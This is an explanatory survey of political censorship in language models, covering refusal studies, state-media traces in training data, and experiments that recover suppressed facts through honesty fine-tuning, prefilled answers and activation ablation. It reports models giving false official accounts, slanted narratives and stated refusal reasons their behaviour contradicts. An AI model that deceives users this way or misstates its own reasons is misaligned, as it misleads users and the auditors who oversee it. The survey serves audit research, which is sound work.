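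The team also varied what the user wanted to do. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors often leave criticism of the government alone but remove posts that could bring people together to act. The Chinese models showed a similar pattern, refusing 60% of requests for help organising people and 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They also refused 54% of requests for help organising in support of the government.

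Yet the models also refused 42% of requests that criticised the government and involved no organising. When the team asked them to classify such requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four Chinese models correctly classified 95% of them as involving no organising. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify some of the requests. The models could distinguish opinion from organising, but the restrictions on their answers didn't closely match that distinction. A company that faces penalties for blocking too little, and none for blocking too much, might well restrict answers this broadly.

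A question about a past massacre doesn't help anyone organise a protest, so it is more like the requests for opinions. The 42% suggests that such questions are at risk too, but this is an extrapolation, because all the requests in the experiment were about present-day political activity.

The language of the request also mattered. In Chinese, 23% of answers to political requests avoided the task without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. The gap in open refusals between requests about China and requests about a foreign country was 62 percentage points in English and about 20 in Chinese. Some of that difference reflects the shift from refusing to evading. Counting evasions as refusals widened the gap in Chinese, but it was still smaller than in English.

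Liu and colleagues say the experiment doesn't show why a model treats China differently. The American results illustrate this, because the American companies have no duty to enforce Article 4, but their models refused almost a quarter of the requests about China and almost none of the others.

### American models and governments that punish criticism

Other countries besides China have this effect on American models. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content moderation decisions. In March 2026 the Board tested eight American models and two from DeepSeek, using seven questions about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively punish criticism of the authorities, and the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) don't. With repetitions, the test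 produced 13,524 answers.

When the Board asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused, on average, 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% for the permissive places and 59% for the restrictive ones, Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%, and GPT-5.2 refused about the same share of both. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

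Local law didn't apply to any of these requests. The Board sent them in English from Australia, to servers mainly in the United States, with the cloud companies' extra filters turned off. Even so, Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the King of Thailand and cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy.

The results only partly match local speech laws. Taiwan protects political speech, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about its authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Turkey punishes criticism of its president, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced every flyer criticizing him that the Board requested. A developer's worries about protesters' safety, a tendency to avoid disputed subjects, and the content of the training data could all contribute, but the Board could not determine the cause.

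The models' explanations cannot settle the question either. When Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make a flyer against President Erdoğan, it cited a rule that applied to any political figure, "regardless of country". But it made the equivalent flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles in all ten attempts, so an auditor who accepted its stated reason would have recorded a rule that its behaviour contradicts.

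### Gaps inherited from a censored press

A model can also reflect a government's views without anyone at the AI company intending it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens. They collected newspaper articles scripted by Chinese officials and articles from an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping, then searched CulturaX, a public collection of training data, for long stretches of the same wording.

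About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents matched, or 1.64%, which is some 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would have missed most of the matches.

To test whether such text changes a model, the team further trained Llama 2, an American model, on the scripted articles. After training on 6,400 of them, the model answered Chinese-language questions about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a smaller effect. The original model described China as an autocracy, while the model trained on the most scripted articles called it a democracy.

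Commercial models show signs of the same influence. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language, and had people compare them without knowing which prompt language had produced each. The judges found the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, compared with around 50% for questions about other subjects. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models tended to favour the government more in that language if the country's press was less free.

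These tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing (2026), a member of the team, repeated them on current models and found that every model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed phrases from state media more often than the older ones.

Much of the press coverage in 2026 draws on the same two studies, so counting each headline as a separate finding would overstate the evidence. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech, new study says* (2026), an Associated Press story from July, covers the Oversight Board's test and the work by Waight and colleagues. In August, Osmonbekov's *AI models can’t hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (2026) described American models giving more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese. Hindustan Times' *Chinese censorship is leaking into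 answers from American AI* (2026) mentions an Anthropic model that refused to make a flyer against Xi Jinping, which matches a result from the Board.

Waight and colleagues measured how favourable the answers were, not whether they left out events. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) measured much the same thing for political figures. It had 19 models describe 3,991 of them and found that the portrayals varied with the language and with the region the model came from. A favourable portrayal of a leader may leave out a massacre, or it may mention the massacre and defend the leader's decision.

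Press censorship can also leave real gaps in a model's knowledge. Pan and Xu point out that decades of deletion have left little about protests and similar events in Chinese online text. A model trained only on Soviet newspapers from the 1980s would attribute the Sverdlovsk deaths to tainted meat. An outsider who saw it repeat this false official account might wrongly suspect the developer of steering its answers.

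Comparing languages is one way to separate the two causes. If censored text were the only cause, a Chinese model should do much better in English, where uncensored accounts are plentiful. Pan and Xu found that models refused less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and other models. The Chinese models also refused far less on 30 topics that the government allows people to discuss. The study of image-and-text models likewise found that a model's origin and the language of the question had independent effects.

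Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM from before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused only 10% of questions. The Chinese models released afterwards refused at least 32%. This is further but weak evidence that the measures increased refusals, because it depends on one early model, whose origins in a university may also have made it less restrictive.

The evidence suggests that refusals are more likely to come from a developer's decision than from an inherited gap in the model's knowledge. A model that lacks information usually guesses, and it generally refuses only if someone has trained it to. Wrong or incomplete answers are much harder to classify because either cause can produce them, and both may well act together.

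### What the answers can show about motive

Naseh and colleagues came closest to a test that separates safety from political censorship. They call a restriction global if R1 and the other leading models all refuse, as they do with instructions for making weapons, and local if only R1 refuses. An existing collection of 1,156 questions on sensitive Chinese topics did not isolate political censorship, because an OpenAI model refused about 83% of them too, and many were harmful requests with a Chinese setting.

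Agreement among developers still doesn't reliably show why a model refuses a question. If one company were stricter about biology than its competitors, its model might be the only one to refuse a question about anthrax, and that refusal would count as local. A refusal to criticise the King of Thailand would count as global if most companies trained their models that way, although it has nothing to do with preventing mass harm.

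*InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will help with propaganda campaigns, compares how often each model helps with harmless political claims and with claims critical of China. The critical claims appear in mainstream reporting and human rights documents, so a model that refuses only those is not filtering out falsehoods. In ten of the 19 models, the rate of help dropped by less than ten percentage points from the harmless claims to the critical ones. Claude Opus 5 helped with 83% of the critical claims and 70% of the harmless ones. Two Chinese developers scored poorly for integrity, partly because of political censorship. The benchmark's overall compliance rate could not separate that censorship from real caution about harm.

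Questioning a model from outside can therefore show that a restriction is selective and rule out some innocent explanations, such as general caution or a lack of ability. It can't show who chose the restriction or why. Liu and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish between three remaining possible explanations for the breadth of the Chinese refusals: companies being careful about vague rules, safety training that spread to neighbouring subjects, and the content of the training data.

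Much of the evidence about motive in the Chinese case comes from documents. Article 4 forbids harm to the nation's image, and the regulator has published what it made companies change. Without those documents, the Chinese models' answers would look like a more extreme version of what American models do. Evidence of a government's motive also doesn't show what a developer intended. According to ABC News, Waight and colleagues found no sign that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots. Chinese officials had scripted newspapers for human readers, and the AI companies later collected the text.

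Matched pairs are harder to build for history than for petitions, because a researcher can't change the country where a real massacre happened and keep everything else the same. Gwangju, the South Korean city where soldiers killed protesters in May 1980, would be a reasonable match for Tiananmen. If a model describes one and refuses to discuss the other, it isn't avoiding violence in general. But the two events differ in how much people have written about them and in which languages, so a researcher would need many pairs with similar coverage, which none of these surveys used.

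A good comparison for the Sverdlovsk leak is the 1978 smallpox outbreak in Birmingham, England, which killed a university medical photographer. Both involved a dangerous pathogen and a laboratory, so a careless biosecurity filter should damage a model's knowledge of both. If the model could describe the Birmingham outbreak in detail but not the Soviet one, biosecurity filtering would be a poor explanation. But nobody need have hidden the leak, since the training data might contain few accounts of it.

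## Experiments inside censored models: are the facts still there?

Researchers can test whether a model that avoids a question about Tiananmen still holds the facts by training it a little further, writing the beginning of its answer, or altering its activations while it answers. If the model then states facts that nobody supplied, it already held them. Most of these experiments use Chinese models, which anyone can download and whose developers trained them to withhold facts that outsiders can check.

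### Recovering facts without teaching them

The largest of these experiments is *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, by Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues. They had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 topics, such as the 1989 killings and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered each question five times. The team kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, used ten to tune their methods, and tested on the other 90. They scored a refusal halfway between a false answer and an accurate one, so most of the questions they kept were ones the model answered falsely rather than ones it always refused.

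The team also needed a list of true facts to look for. GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, answered each question 20 times. They split its answers into single facts, kept those that appeared at least three times, and had another model check them. This left more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. For a question about how people in China commemorate 4 June 1989, the list includes candles, the Goddess of Democracy statue and the photograph known as Tank Man.

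The team tried several ways to get the censored models to state these facts. One was honesty training, or fine-tuning on examples, unrelated to the censored topics, in which an assistant answers honestly despite instructions to deceive or admits to an earlier deception. Another was to begin the prompt with 16 of the model's own correct answers to unrelated questions. A third was to have the model continue a document in which a "Chinese AI" had just given the official line and an "Unbiased AI" was about to reply.

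The table gives the share of facts recovered from ten answers per question. A fact counts as recovered if more answers state it than contradict it. The team did not try honesty training on the three largest models.

| Model | Usual answers | Honesty training | 16 sample answers | Document to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 26.5% | 73.2% | 49.7% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8% | 77.3% | 85.9% | 85.1% |
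| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% | – | 92.0% | 86.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | – | 87.4% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | – | 67.2% | 80.5% |

The rise from 26.5% to 73.2% is good evidence of suppression. Training on examples unrelated to China can't teach a model about the Goddess of Democracy, so the facts must already have been in the weights. They didn't come from a Western model through the training examples, since the methods generally worked better when the censored models wrote the examples themselves. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also made the answers more truthful, much as ordinary Wikipedia text undid Circuit Breaking in the biology experiments. Some of these methods may therefore work by weakening the censorship rather than making the model more honest.

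Guessing probably accounts for some of the increase. A model trained to be candid may be more likely to make unflattering guesses about a government, and some of those guesses will match the list. For example, a model could guess that mourners light candles without knowing much about China. As with leak@k, measuring the effect of guessing would require a model that never learned the facts, and the study didn't include one. Names and specific incidents are much harder to guess, so the conclusion about suppression still seems sound, but the 73% figure doesn't measure how much the model knows.

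### Why the missing facts don't show removal

After honesty training, the smaller Qwen model still failed to give 27% of the facts. It contradicted 20.2% of them and never mentioned the other 6.6%. A contradiction may mean that the training had not fully undone the censorship. An omission may just reflect the length of the answer, since few answers of normal length cover 17 separate facts. Even GPT-4.1 mini, whose answers were the source of the facts, never mentioned 1.4% of them when the team retested it. The smaller Qwen model may also never have learned some of the facts.

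Results also depend on the method. Honesty training worked best on the smaller Qwen model but was only middling on Qwen3-32B, where the sample answers recovered about nine percentage points more than honesty training did. An auditor who tried only honesty training would have counted that difference as missing knowledge. To make a case for removal, the auditor would need to show that the base model gives a fact, that no method gets the finished model to give it, and that the finished model can still recall equally obscure facts about uncensored events.

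Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise their own false answers. When the team presented an answer as another model's work, Qwen3-32B flagged 81% of its own untruthful answers and 8% of its truthful ones. It may have been responding partly to the style of official statements, but the result suggests it can often detect that the official account is wrong. Asking a model directly whether it had just given any inaccurate information was less reliable. The smaller Qwen model answered yes after 21% of its untruthful answers and 52% of its truthful ones.

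*Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) avoids the need to draw out an answer by comparing the probability a model gives to a true statement with the probabilities it gives to false ones. It uses 31 facts on eight topics. An eight-billion-parameter model gave a much higher probability to the statement that China's government had used military force against civilian protesters in 1989 than to three false versions, including one in which the gathering was a patriotic celebration. The model failed on a more provocative item, that China censors discussion of the massacre. But that item is about censorship today, so failing it doesn't show that the model lacks facts about 1989.

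### When the censorship entered the model

Recovering the facts shows that they survived training, but not which stage of training taught the model to withhold them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) investigated this with the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5. The researchers trained the base version to reproduce the chat version's activations on harmless text, to try to remove the ordinary differences between the two, then looked for prompts on which they still differed. WeightWatch instead subtracts one model's weights from another's.

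The match carried over to everything except a group of prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics, which differed more than any other group. When the researchers repeated this with the base and chat versions of Llama 2, the Chinese topics differed less than the average harmless prompt. A gap in the original training data would affect both versions of Qwen, so the difference probably comes from something Alibaba did after finishing the base model. The result doesn't show whether the chat version lost any facts, and the researchers say the study can't establish intent.

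### Probes, directions and ablation

If the facts are still there, something in the model must keep them out of its answers. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) looked for this mechanism in the activations of nine openly available models, using three standard tools.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts something about the text the model is processing. Frank trained probes that perfectly separated 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 comparable harmless ones. This is weak evidence, because probes also perfectly separated food from technology, and even prompts that Frank had labelled at random. Each set of activations in Qwen3-8B contains 4,096 numbers, and with only 48 examples a classifier can nearly always find some combination of those numbers that fits. In a better test, probes trained on five political topics and tried on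 a sixth were right 94–100% of the time on average in the eight models tested, compared with about 50% for randomly labelled examples. The models therefore represent something like political sensitivity in general. That doesn't mean they censor sensitive topics, since a model that answers such questions freely can also recognise the subject.

A direction is a pattern of change across all the activations in a layer. To find the political direction, Frank took the average activations on sensitive prompts and subtracted the average on the harmless ones. The safety direction came from harmful and harmless requests in the same way. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions $u$ and $v$ agree:

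$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Ablation removes a direction from the activations while the model is working, so that a researcher can see what changes in the answers. If $h$ is the list of activations and $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length one, the altered activations are

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

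where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 1$, this takes out exactly the part of $h$ that lies along the direction.

Political and safety directions were nearly unrelated in four of the five models Frank compared, with cosines no higher than 0.07. The fifth, GLM-4-9B from the Chinese company Zhipu, had a cosine of 0.93 in an early layer. But when Frank defined the political direction with a broader set of prompts, the cosine fell to 0.16, which was within the margin of error of zero. A small sample had also misled Frank earlier, when another Chinese model, Yi-1.5-9B, had a cosine of 0.83 with eight pairs of safety prompts but 0.06 with 120 pairs.

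### When ablation produced the wrong event

Ablating the political direction in Qwen3-8B stopped the refusals but didn't make the model give the facts. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief opening to public criticism in 1950s China. Of 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event, 20% had the wrong date, 19% were incoherent, and only 1% were accurate. Frank's headline figure of 72% for confabulation also includes vague answers that had drifted off the subject.

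Frank suggests that in this model the political direction also carries facts about the events, so that removing one damages the other. There may be a simpler explanation. The strengths Frank tried on Qwen3-8B ran from 2 to 20, and the formula gives

$$h' \cdot \hat v = (1-\alpha)(h \cdot \hat v)$$

At a strength of 8, where the refusals stopped, the activations along the direction were therefore seven times as large as before, with the opposite sign. That is a large push away from the subject of Chinese politics, so it isn't surprising that the model ended up on a different subject. Repeating the test with $\alpha = 1$ would help distinguish between the two explanations.

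The wrong events in the model's answers are probably damage from the test itself. Ablating the safety direction in the same model produced no wrong events, and 13% of those answers were partly factual. Casademunt and colleagues also recovered many facts from two other Qwen3 models with gentler methods. An auditor who saw only the Pearl Harbor answer might still conclude that someone had removed Tiananmen from the model.

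Frank reports that ablation gave accurate answers in the other three models, but the number of accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32. These models already refused few political questions, so ablation had little censorship to remove. Ablating directions unrelated to politics, such as formality, had much less effect on refusals. This is reasonable evidence that the political direction plays some part in them.

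A follow-up, Frank's *How Alignment Routes* (2026), traced the process in more detail with 120 pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-8B, a signal that the prompt is sensitive forms around layers 15 and 16. A small component in layer 17 responds to it, and components in later layers amplify the signal, pushing the model towards a refusal. Disabling the layer-17 component weakened the contribution of five of the six later components that Frank tested.

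Such internal effects don't always change what a user sees. In Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which Frank tested with harmful requests, disabling the equivalent component left 32 of 33 refusals in place, while intervening on ten components across several layers left eight, according to human raters. Political censorship in Qwen and refusal of harmful requests in Phi both involved an early trigger and later amplifiers, so finding this arrangement in a model would not show which of the two its developer intended.

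### Tiananmen and Kent State

Frank also built matched pairs of questions about history, which the surveys of petitions and flyers lacked. Each of 32 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects is paired with a question of the same structure about another place. Tiananmen is paired with Kent State, the Ohio university where National Guard soldiers shot and killed four students in 1970. Questions on Xinjiang are paired with questions on the American internment of people of Japanese descent during the Second World War, and questions on Tibet with questions on Western Sahara.

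Frank tested the pairs on 46 models, 38 of which gave usable results. Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE censored the Chinese version 74 percentage points more often than its counterpart. The gap was 38 points for Amazon's Nova, an American model, and 21 for a model from the Chinese company Meituan. For 29 models, including several Chinese ones, the gap was within ten points in either direction. Frank's separate counts of Qwen3-8B's refusals range from 7.5% to 25%, so the 74-point gap presumably also includes evasive or slanted answers.

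An earlier version of the test, with eight questions, gave very different results. When Frank used all 32 questions, Kimi K2's gap fell from 88 points to 9, and ERNIE's reversed direction, from −50 points to 74. With eight questions, a single answer moves the result by 12.5 points. Even 32 questions are few for a test that an auditor might use to accuse a company of censorship.

The pairs aren't equal in severity either. Soldiers killed far more people in Beijing than at Kent State, and a cautious model might treat the larger massacre differently. But a cautious model should also respond to how a question is worded, and Frank tested each subject in four versions, from neutral to provocative. Phi refused only the more provocative versions, such as a prompt calling Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator, whereas Chinese models refused even a plain question about what happened at Tiananmen Square.

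This contrast helps rule out caution about tone. It can't by itself separate censorship from the protection of hazardous knowledge, because a biosecurity rule also depends on the subject. A model with such a rule should refuse to explain how to culture anthrax however politely someone asks. An auditor could learn more by asking for both technical and historical detail about one subject, such as anthrax. The evidence that models refuse a topic outright is also narrow. In Frank's follow-up, Qwen3-8B refused nine of 120 political prompts, and eight of the nine were the ones on Tiananmen.

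Another comparison keeps the weights and the subject the same but changes the language. GLM-Z1, a reasoning model from Zhipu, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, but in Chinese it refused questions on Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. The English answers show that the model had the facts, and getting them took no ablation or further training.

### From refusal to narrative steering

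Frank had an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate answers to 16 sensitive questions in Chinese from 1 (neutral and informative) to 5 (official talking points that deny established facts). The scores for successive Qwen models were:

| Model | Released | Refusals, out of 16 | Average steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
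| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

The steering score leaves out refusals. On the matching Western questions, the models scored about 1. By the steering score, the answers became more slanted between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, but an auditor who counted only refusals would conclude that Alibaba had stopped censoring.

The evidence for this trend is a few answers scored by Gemini, whose reliability as a judge is doubtful. In a separate comparison, Gemini classified 43 answers as politically evasive, and a human rater agreed on only 14 of them. Nobody checked Qwen3.5's perfect scores against human ratings. Human reviewers read 128 Chinese-language answers from four other models and found official propaganda in 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and none of GLM-4-9B's. A second reviewer largely agreed. Narrative steering was therefore common in Qwen by 2024, but the increase since then is much less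 certain.

Casademunt and colleagues found that the much larger Qwen3.5-397B refused to answer their questions 19% of the time, so refusals haven't disappeared from this generation of models. But 44% of its answers contradicted at least one reference fact, which supports Frank's broader point that false accounts are more common than refusals.

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* gave Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.7 the same images, on subjects including Tiananmen and Tibet, with the same neutral request to describe them. The Chinese models' state-aligned answers endorsed the official position, used euphemisms or deflected the question, and one refusal also included an endorsement. Liu and colleagues warn that counting only explicit refusals understates how often models withhold help on political topics in Chinese.

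China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) finds that Alibaba's Qwen3 models generally give positive information about anything related to China. It connects this with "information guidance", a policy China's government adopted after the 1989 killings, in which officials tell the media which accounts to emphasise, burying unwanted facts under preferred ones. A company that took this approach would need its model to answer questions about history, which China's testing rules also encourage.

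### If a developer called history a safety matter

It would be a mistake to use the cosine between the political and safety directions to test the purpose of a model's censorship. The idea behind such a test is that the directions might overlap if the model treats a massacre as a safety matter, and might not if its developer added political censorship separately.

Yi-1.5-9B refused none of the political questions in English and only 6% in Chinese, yet its two directions were as unrelated as those in Qwen3-8B. A low cosine therefore can't distinguish a heavily censored model from one with almost no political refusals. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 activations would typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so values near zero are unremarkable and may only reflect a difference in subject, such as between Tibet and computer hacking.

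A comparison between two undisputed hazards is missing. Frank's safety direction averages over hacking, fraud, violence, drugs and other harms. If the direction for biological weapons were as far from the one for hacking as either is from the one for Tiananmen, the distance to Tiananmen would not be evidence of anything specific to politics.

Unrelated directions can also lead to the same refusals. Frank found that ablating the safety direction in Qwen3-8B partly lifted political censorship, although the cosine between the safety and political directions was only about 0.05. Still, 35% of the answers that reviewers coded were refusals, and Frank treats a shared mechanism as a hypothesis. A low cosine therefore doesn't prove that a developer handled safety and politics separately.

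China already provides a partial test of relabelling, because its official list of risks puts subversion alongside terrorism. The directions in Qwen and DeepSeek were still nearly unrelated. This suggests that models distinguish the two subjects even when an official label groups them, as expected, since a model has to tell a massacre from a bomb to say anything useful about either. But if a developer trained both kinds of refusal together, with the same wording and the same safety reasons, the model could well develop one shared mechanism for turning that recognition into a refusal.

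Researchers could test this on a model with few political refusals, such as Yi. They would train one copy to refuse questions about a massacre and questions about weapons in separate stages, with a different explanation for each. They would train a second copy on the same questions, with the same number of examples, but in a single stage and with safety as the explanation for both. If ablating the weapons refusals also lifted the massacre refusals in the second copy but not the first, the internal separation would reflect how the developer organised the training, and a censor could remove it by training both refusals together with the same explanation.

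## Archival rules: when destroying or closing a record is legitimate

A developer might be able to make political and safety refusals look alike inside a model, so an auditor who wants to know the reason for a removal also has to look at how people decided on it. Archivists have far more experience with such decisions than AI developers. They destroy most of the records that come to them, so much of their ethics concerns how to decide which records to destroy.

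The usual reason for destroying records is cost. US federal agencies alone create billions of records a year. The Society of American Archivists' *SAA Core Values Statement and Code of Ethics*, last revised in August 2025, requires archivists to be selective because nobody can afford to keep most documents forever. According to an older American code quoted in *Preservation and Archives Professionals*, archivists should be as diligent in disposing of worthless records as in keeping valuable ones.

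The codes restrict the reasons for destruction. American archivists should not destroy records "to conceal facts or distort evidence". Under the International Council on Archives' *Code of Ethics for Archivists* (1996), archivists should resist pressure from any source to do so, judge records impartially, and keep a permanent record of all their archival work. These rules directly address purpose, which the mathematical definitions of unlearning do not. But a rule against bad motives is hard to apply to someone who hides them, and the Society of American Archivists has called an earlier version of its code aspirational and said it has no means of enforcing a code. Governments that want to control destruction therefore rely mainly on procedure.

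### How a US agency gets permission

A US agency may not destroy records without approval from the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives. The agency first drafts a disposal schedule, a published rule on which records an office may destroy, when, and on whose authority.

The next stage is appraisal, in which an archivist decides whether records have lasting value. As the National Archives' *NARA Appraisal and Approval* explains, the appraiser works for the National Archives, not the agency that wants to destroy the records. The appraiser can ask to see samples and question the agency's staff about their reasons. Records may be worth keeping as evidence of what the government did or for what they reveal about American society. The appraiser then writes a report justifying the proposed disposal, and other offices in the National Archives comment on it. Neither the agency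 nor the National Archives can change the schedule without the other's agreement.

The public gets 45 days to comment on proposed records schedules. The National Archives' *Records Schedules; Availability and Request for Comments* (2026), a notice from April, lists seven, including one for a system that tracks discipline in federal prisons and another for a system that dispenses medication. Anyone could read the schedules and the appraisers' memos online. This process is fairly new. According to the National Archives' *Improving the Public Comment Process for Records Schedules* (2019), people previously had to request copies by mail or email and had only 30 days to respond.

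Comments can change the outcome. In the National Archives' *Further Insight into NARA's Records Scheduling Process* (2019), the Archivist at the time described receiving thousands of comments on schedules submitted by the Department of the Interior and the immigration enforcement agency. In some cases the agencies then agreed to keep records longer or permanently. Under the 2026 notice, the National Archives publishes its reply to comments only after the Archivist has made the final decision, so critics can't answer its reasons beforehand.

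Even under an approved schedule, an agency must keep records for the full period the schedule sets, and longer if someone needs them for a lawsuit or has requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The National Archives can also withdraw its approval if destruction would harm the government's interests or somebody's rights. In November 2026, Democrats on the House Education and Workforce Committee reminded one agency in a letter that unlawful destruction is punishable by up to three years in prison, and that an agency head must report even a threat of it to the Archivist.

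The paperwork on destroyed records is kept after the records are gone. The National Archives permanently keeps the dossier on each appraisal, and its public repository contains every schedule it has approved since 1973. Many organisations also keep a certificate of destruction, which states what they destroyed, when, how and under which schedule. A historian who finds a gap can use these documents to learn which office asked for the destruction and why.

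### When the approver has an interest

This system depends on the Archivist being independent of the agencies that want to destroy records. According to the Federal News Network's *Marco Rubio out as acting head of National Archives* (2026), Rubio was acting Archivist for nearly a year while also serving as Secretary of State. A State Department request to destroy records during that time would have gone to the department's own head for approval. This does not show that Rubio approved anything improper, but his approval would not have been an independent check. The National Archives' *Bradford P. Wilson Confirmed by U.S. Senate as 12th Archivist* (2026) reports that the Senate confirmed Wilson as the permanent successor in August 2026.

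The National Archives also approves its own schedules, which is a smaller conflict built into the system. One of the seven schedules in the April notice covered the Archives' own data on other agencies' requests for permission to destroy records, though the public could still comment on it.

A government could also follow much of this procedure to censor. A company that removed accounts of a massacre under China's rules for AI training data could show a published standard and a regulator's approval. The removal would still fail the archivists' test, because the rule excludes such accounts for damaging the nation's image, which is a reason for concealing facts. Publishing the rule at least lets outsiders see that reason and object to it.

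### Closing a record instead

Archivists can close a valuable record that is dangerous or private instead of destroying it. They keep the record but restrict who may see it. Under the Council's 1996 code, archivists should protect privacy and national security "without destroying information". According to a joint statement by the Council and IFLA, the international library federation, archivists store files full of personal data securely until the files are no longer sensitive or the people in them have died.

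A closed record could stay closed forever, so the codes set conditions on closure. American archivists should document why they have imposed a restriction and how long it will last. The 1996 code requires archivists to tell readers when restricted documents have been temporarily removed from a file. The Council's 2012 Principles of Access to Archives require institutions to disclose that closed material exists. They also give users a right to appeal when an archive refuses them access. Victims of serious international crimes should be able to see evidence of those crimes even when the archive is closed to everyone else.

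Reversibility can be a drawback when the person asking for erasure has a legitimate claim. Sweden's data law of 1973 gave citizens the right to ask for their data to be deleted from government records. Large data owners responded by encrypting data instead, which kept it recoverable and so was no substitute for deletion to someone who wanted the government to lose the information.

A model that openly refuses to discuss an event is closer to a closed archive than a model that has lost the facts is, but most refusals don't meet the conditions for closure. A user rarely learns who imposed the restriction, when anyone will review it or how to appeal. Narrative steering is worse by this standard, because the model gives a fluent official account, as DeepSeek's R1 did on Taiwan, without telling the user that anything is missing.

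### The right to know and the right to erasure

International principles go further than professional codes in protecting records of atrocities. The United Nations' Updated Set of Principles to Combat Impunity, which the legal scholar Diane Orentlicher prepared in 2005, recognises a people's right to know the truth about past atrocities. It says the state therefore has a duty to preserve archives and other evidence of human rights violations, and it calls for penalties to stop anyone removing, destroying, hiding or falsifying them. Under the principles, governments may restrict access to protect victims' privacy and safety, but may not use formal access requirements to censor.

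The principles also offer an alternative to deletion. People who dispute what a state file says about them can add a reply, and the archive must then produce the two documents together. A chatbot could do the same by reporting an accusation along with the response to it.

These principles are not a treaty, and they place duties on states rather than AI companies. They address serious violations of human rights and the laws of war, so an accident such as the Sverdlovsk leak might fall outside them. They cover a government that destroys its own files on a massacre. It is less clear whether they cover the same government when it orders a company to remove the massacre from a model. The files would survive, but the order would defeat the purpose of the right to know.

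The European right to erasure has exceptions that protect history. Under Article 17(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation, a person can't insist on erasure where an organisation needs the data for freedom of expression and information, for legal claims, or for archiving in the public interest and historical research. The exception for archives and research applies only if erasure would make the work impossible or seriously impair it. An explanatory passage in the regulation gives archives on genocide, war crimes and political behaviour under former totalitarian regimes as examples of what member states may protect.

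The regulation's archiving exemption is meant for archives with a legal duty to acquire and preserve records. A company that sells a chatbot has no such duty, so it would probably have to rely on the exemption for freedom of expression instead. The right to erasure also covers only the personal data of living people. No official could use it to demand that a company remove a massacre itself from its model, but several officials could each ask the company to remove their own part in it. If the company granted every request, the model might still give the date and the number of dead but no longer say who gave the orders.

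Computer scientists have paid little attention to these limits. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) finds that technical work on deletion, including machine unlearning, is motivated by the right but largely leaves out the law and policy.

### Five kinds of erasure

Scholars who study erasure across archives, media and art sort it into five types by who erases and why. The last column applies these types to AI models.

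| Type | Example outside AI | Possible equivalent in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Repressive | Soviet officials airbrush a discredited man out of an 1897 group photograph | A developer makes a model unlearn a massacre because a government wants it forgotten |
| Protective | Soviet families deface disgraced relatives in their own photographs, in case the secret police find them | A developer removes someone's medical history, or a method for making a virus more dangerous |
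| Operative | An archive discards routine files to save space | A filter drops badly formatted web pages |
| Amending | A writer deletes a sentence while revising | A developer replaces a wrong date |
| Calamitous or neglectful | Fire destroys a museum's collection, or links on a website stop working | A survivors' website goes offline before anyone collects it for training |

An examiner has to rule out the innocent explanations, operative and neglectful erasure, before accusing a developer of censorship. Both are common. One count found that three-quarters of the links in the online *Harvard Law Review* no longer worked.

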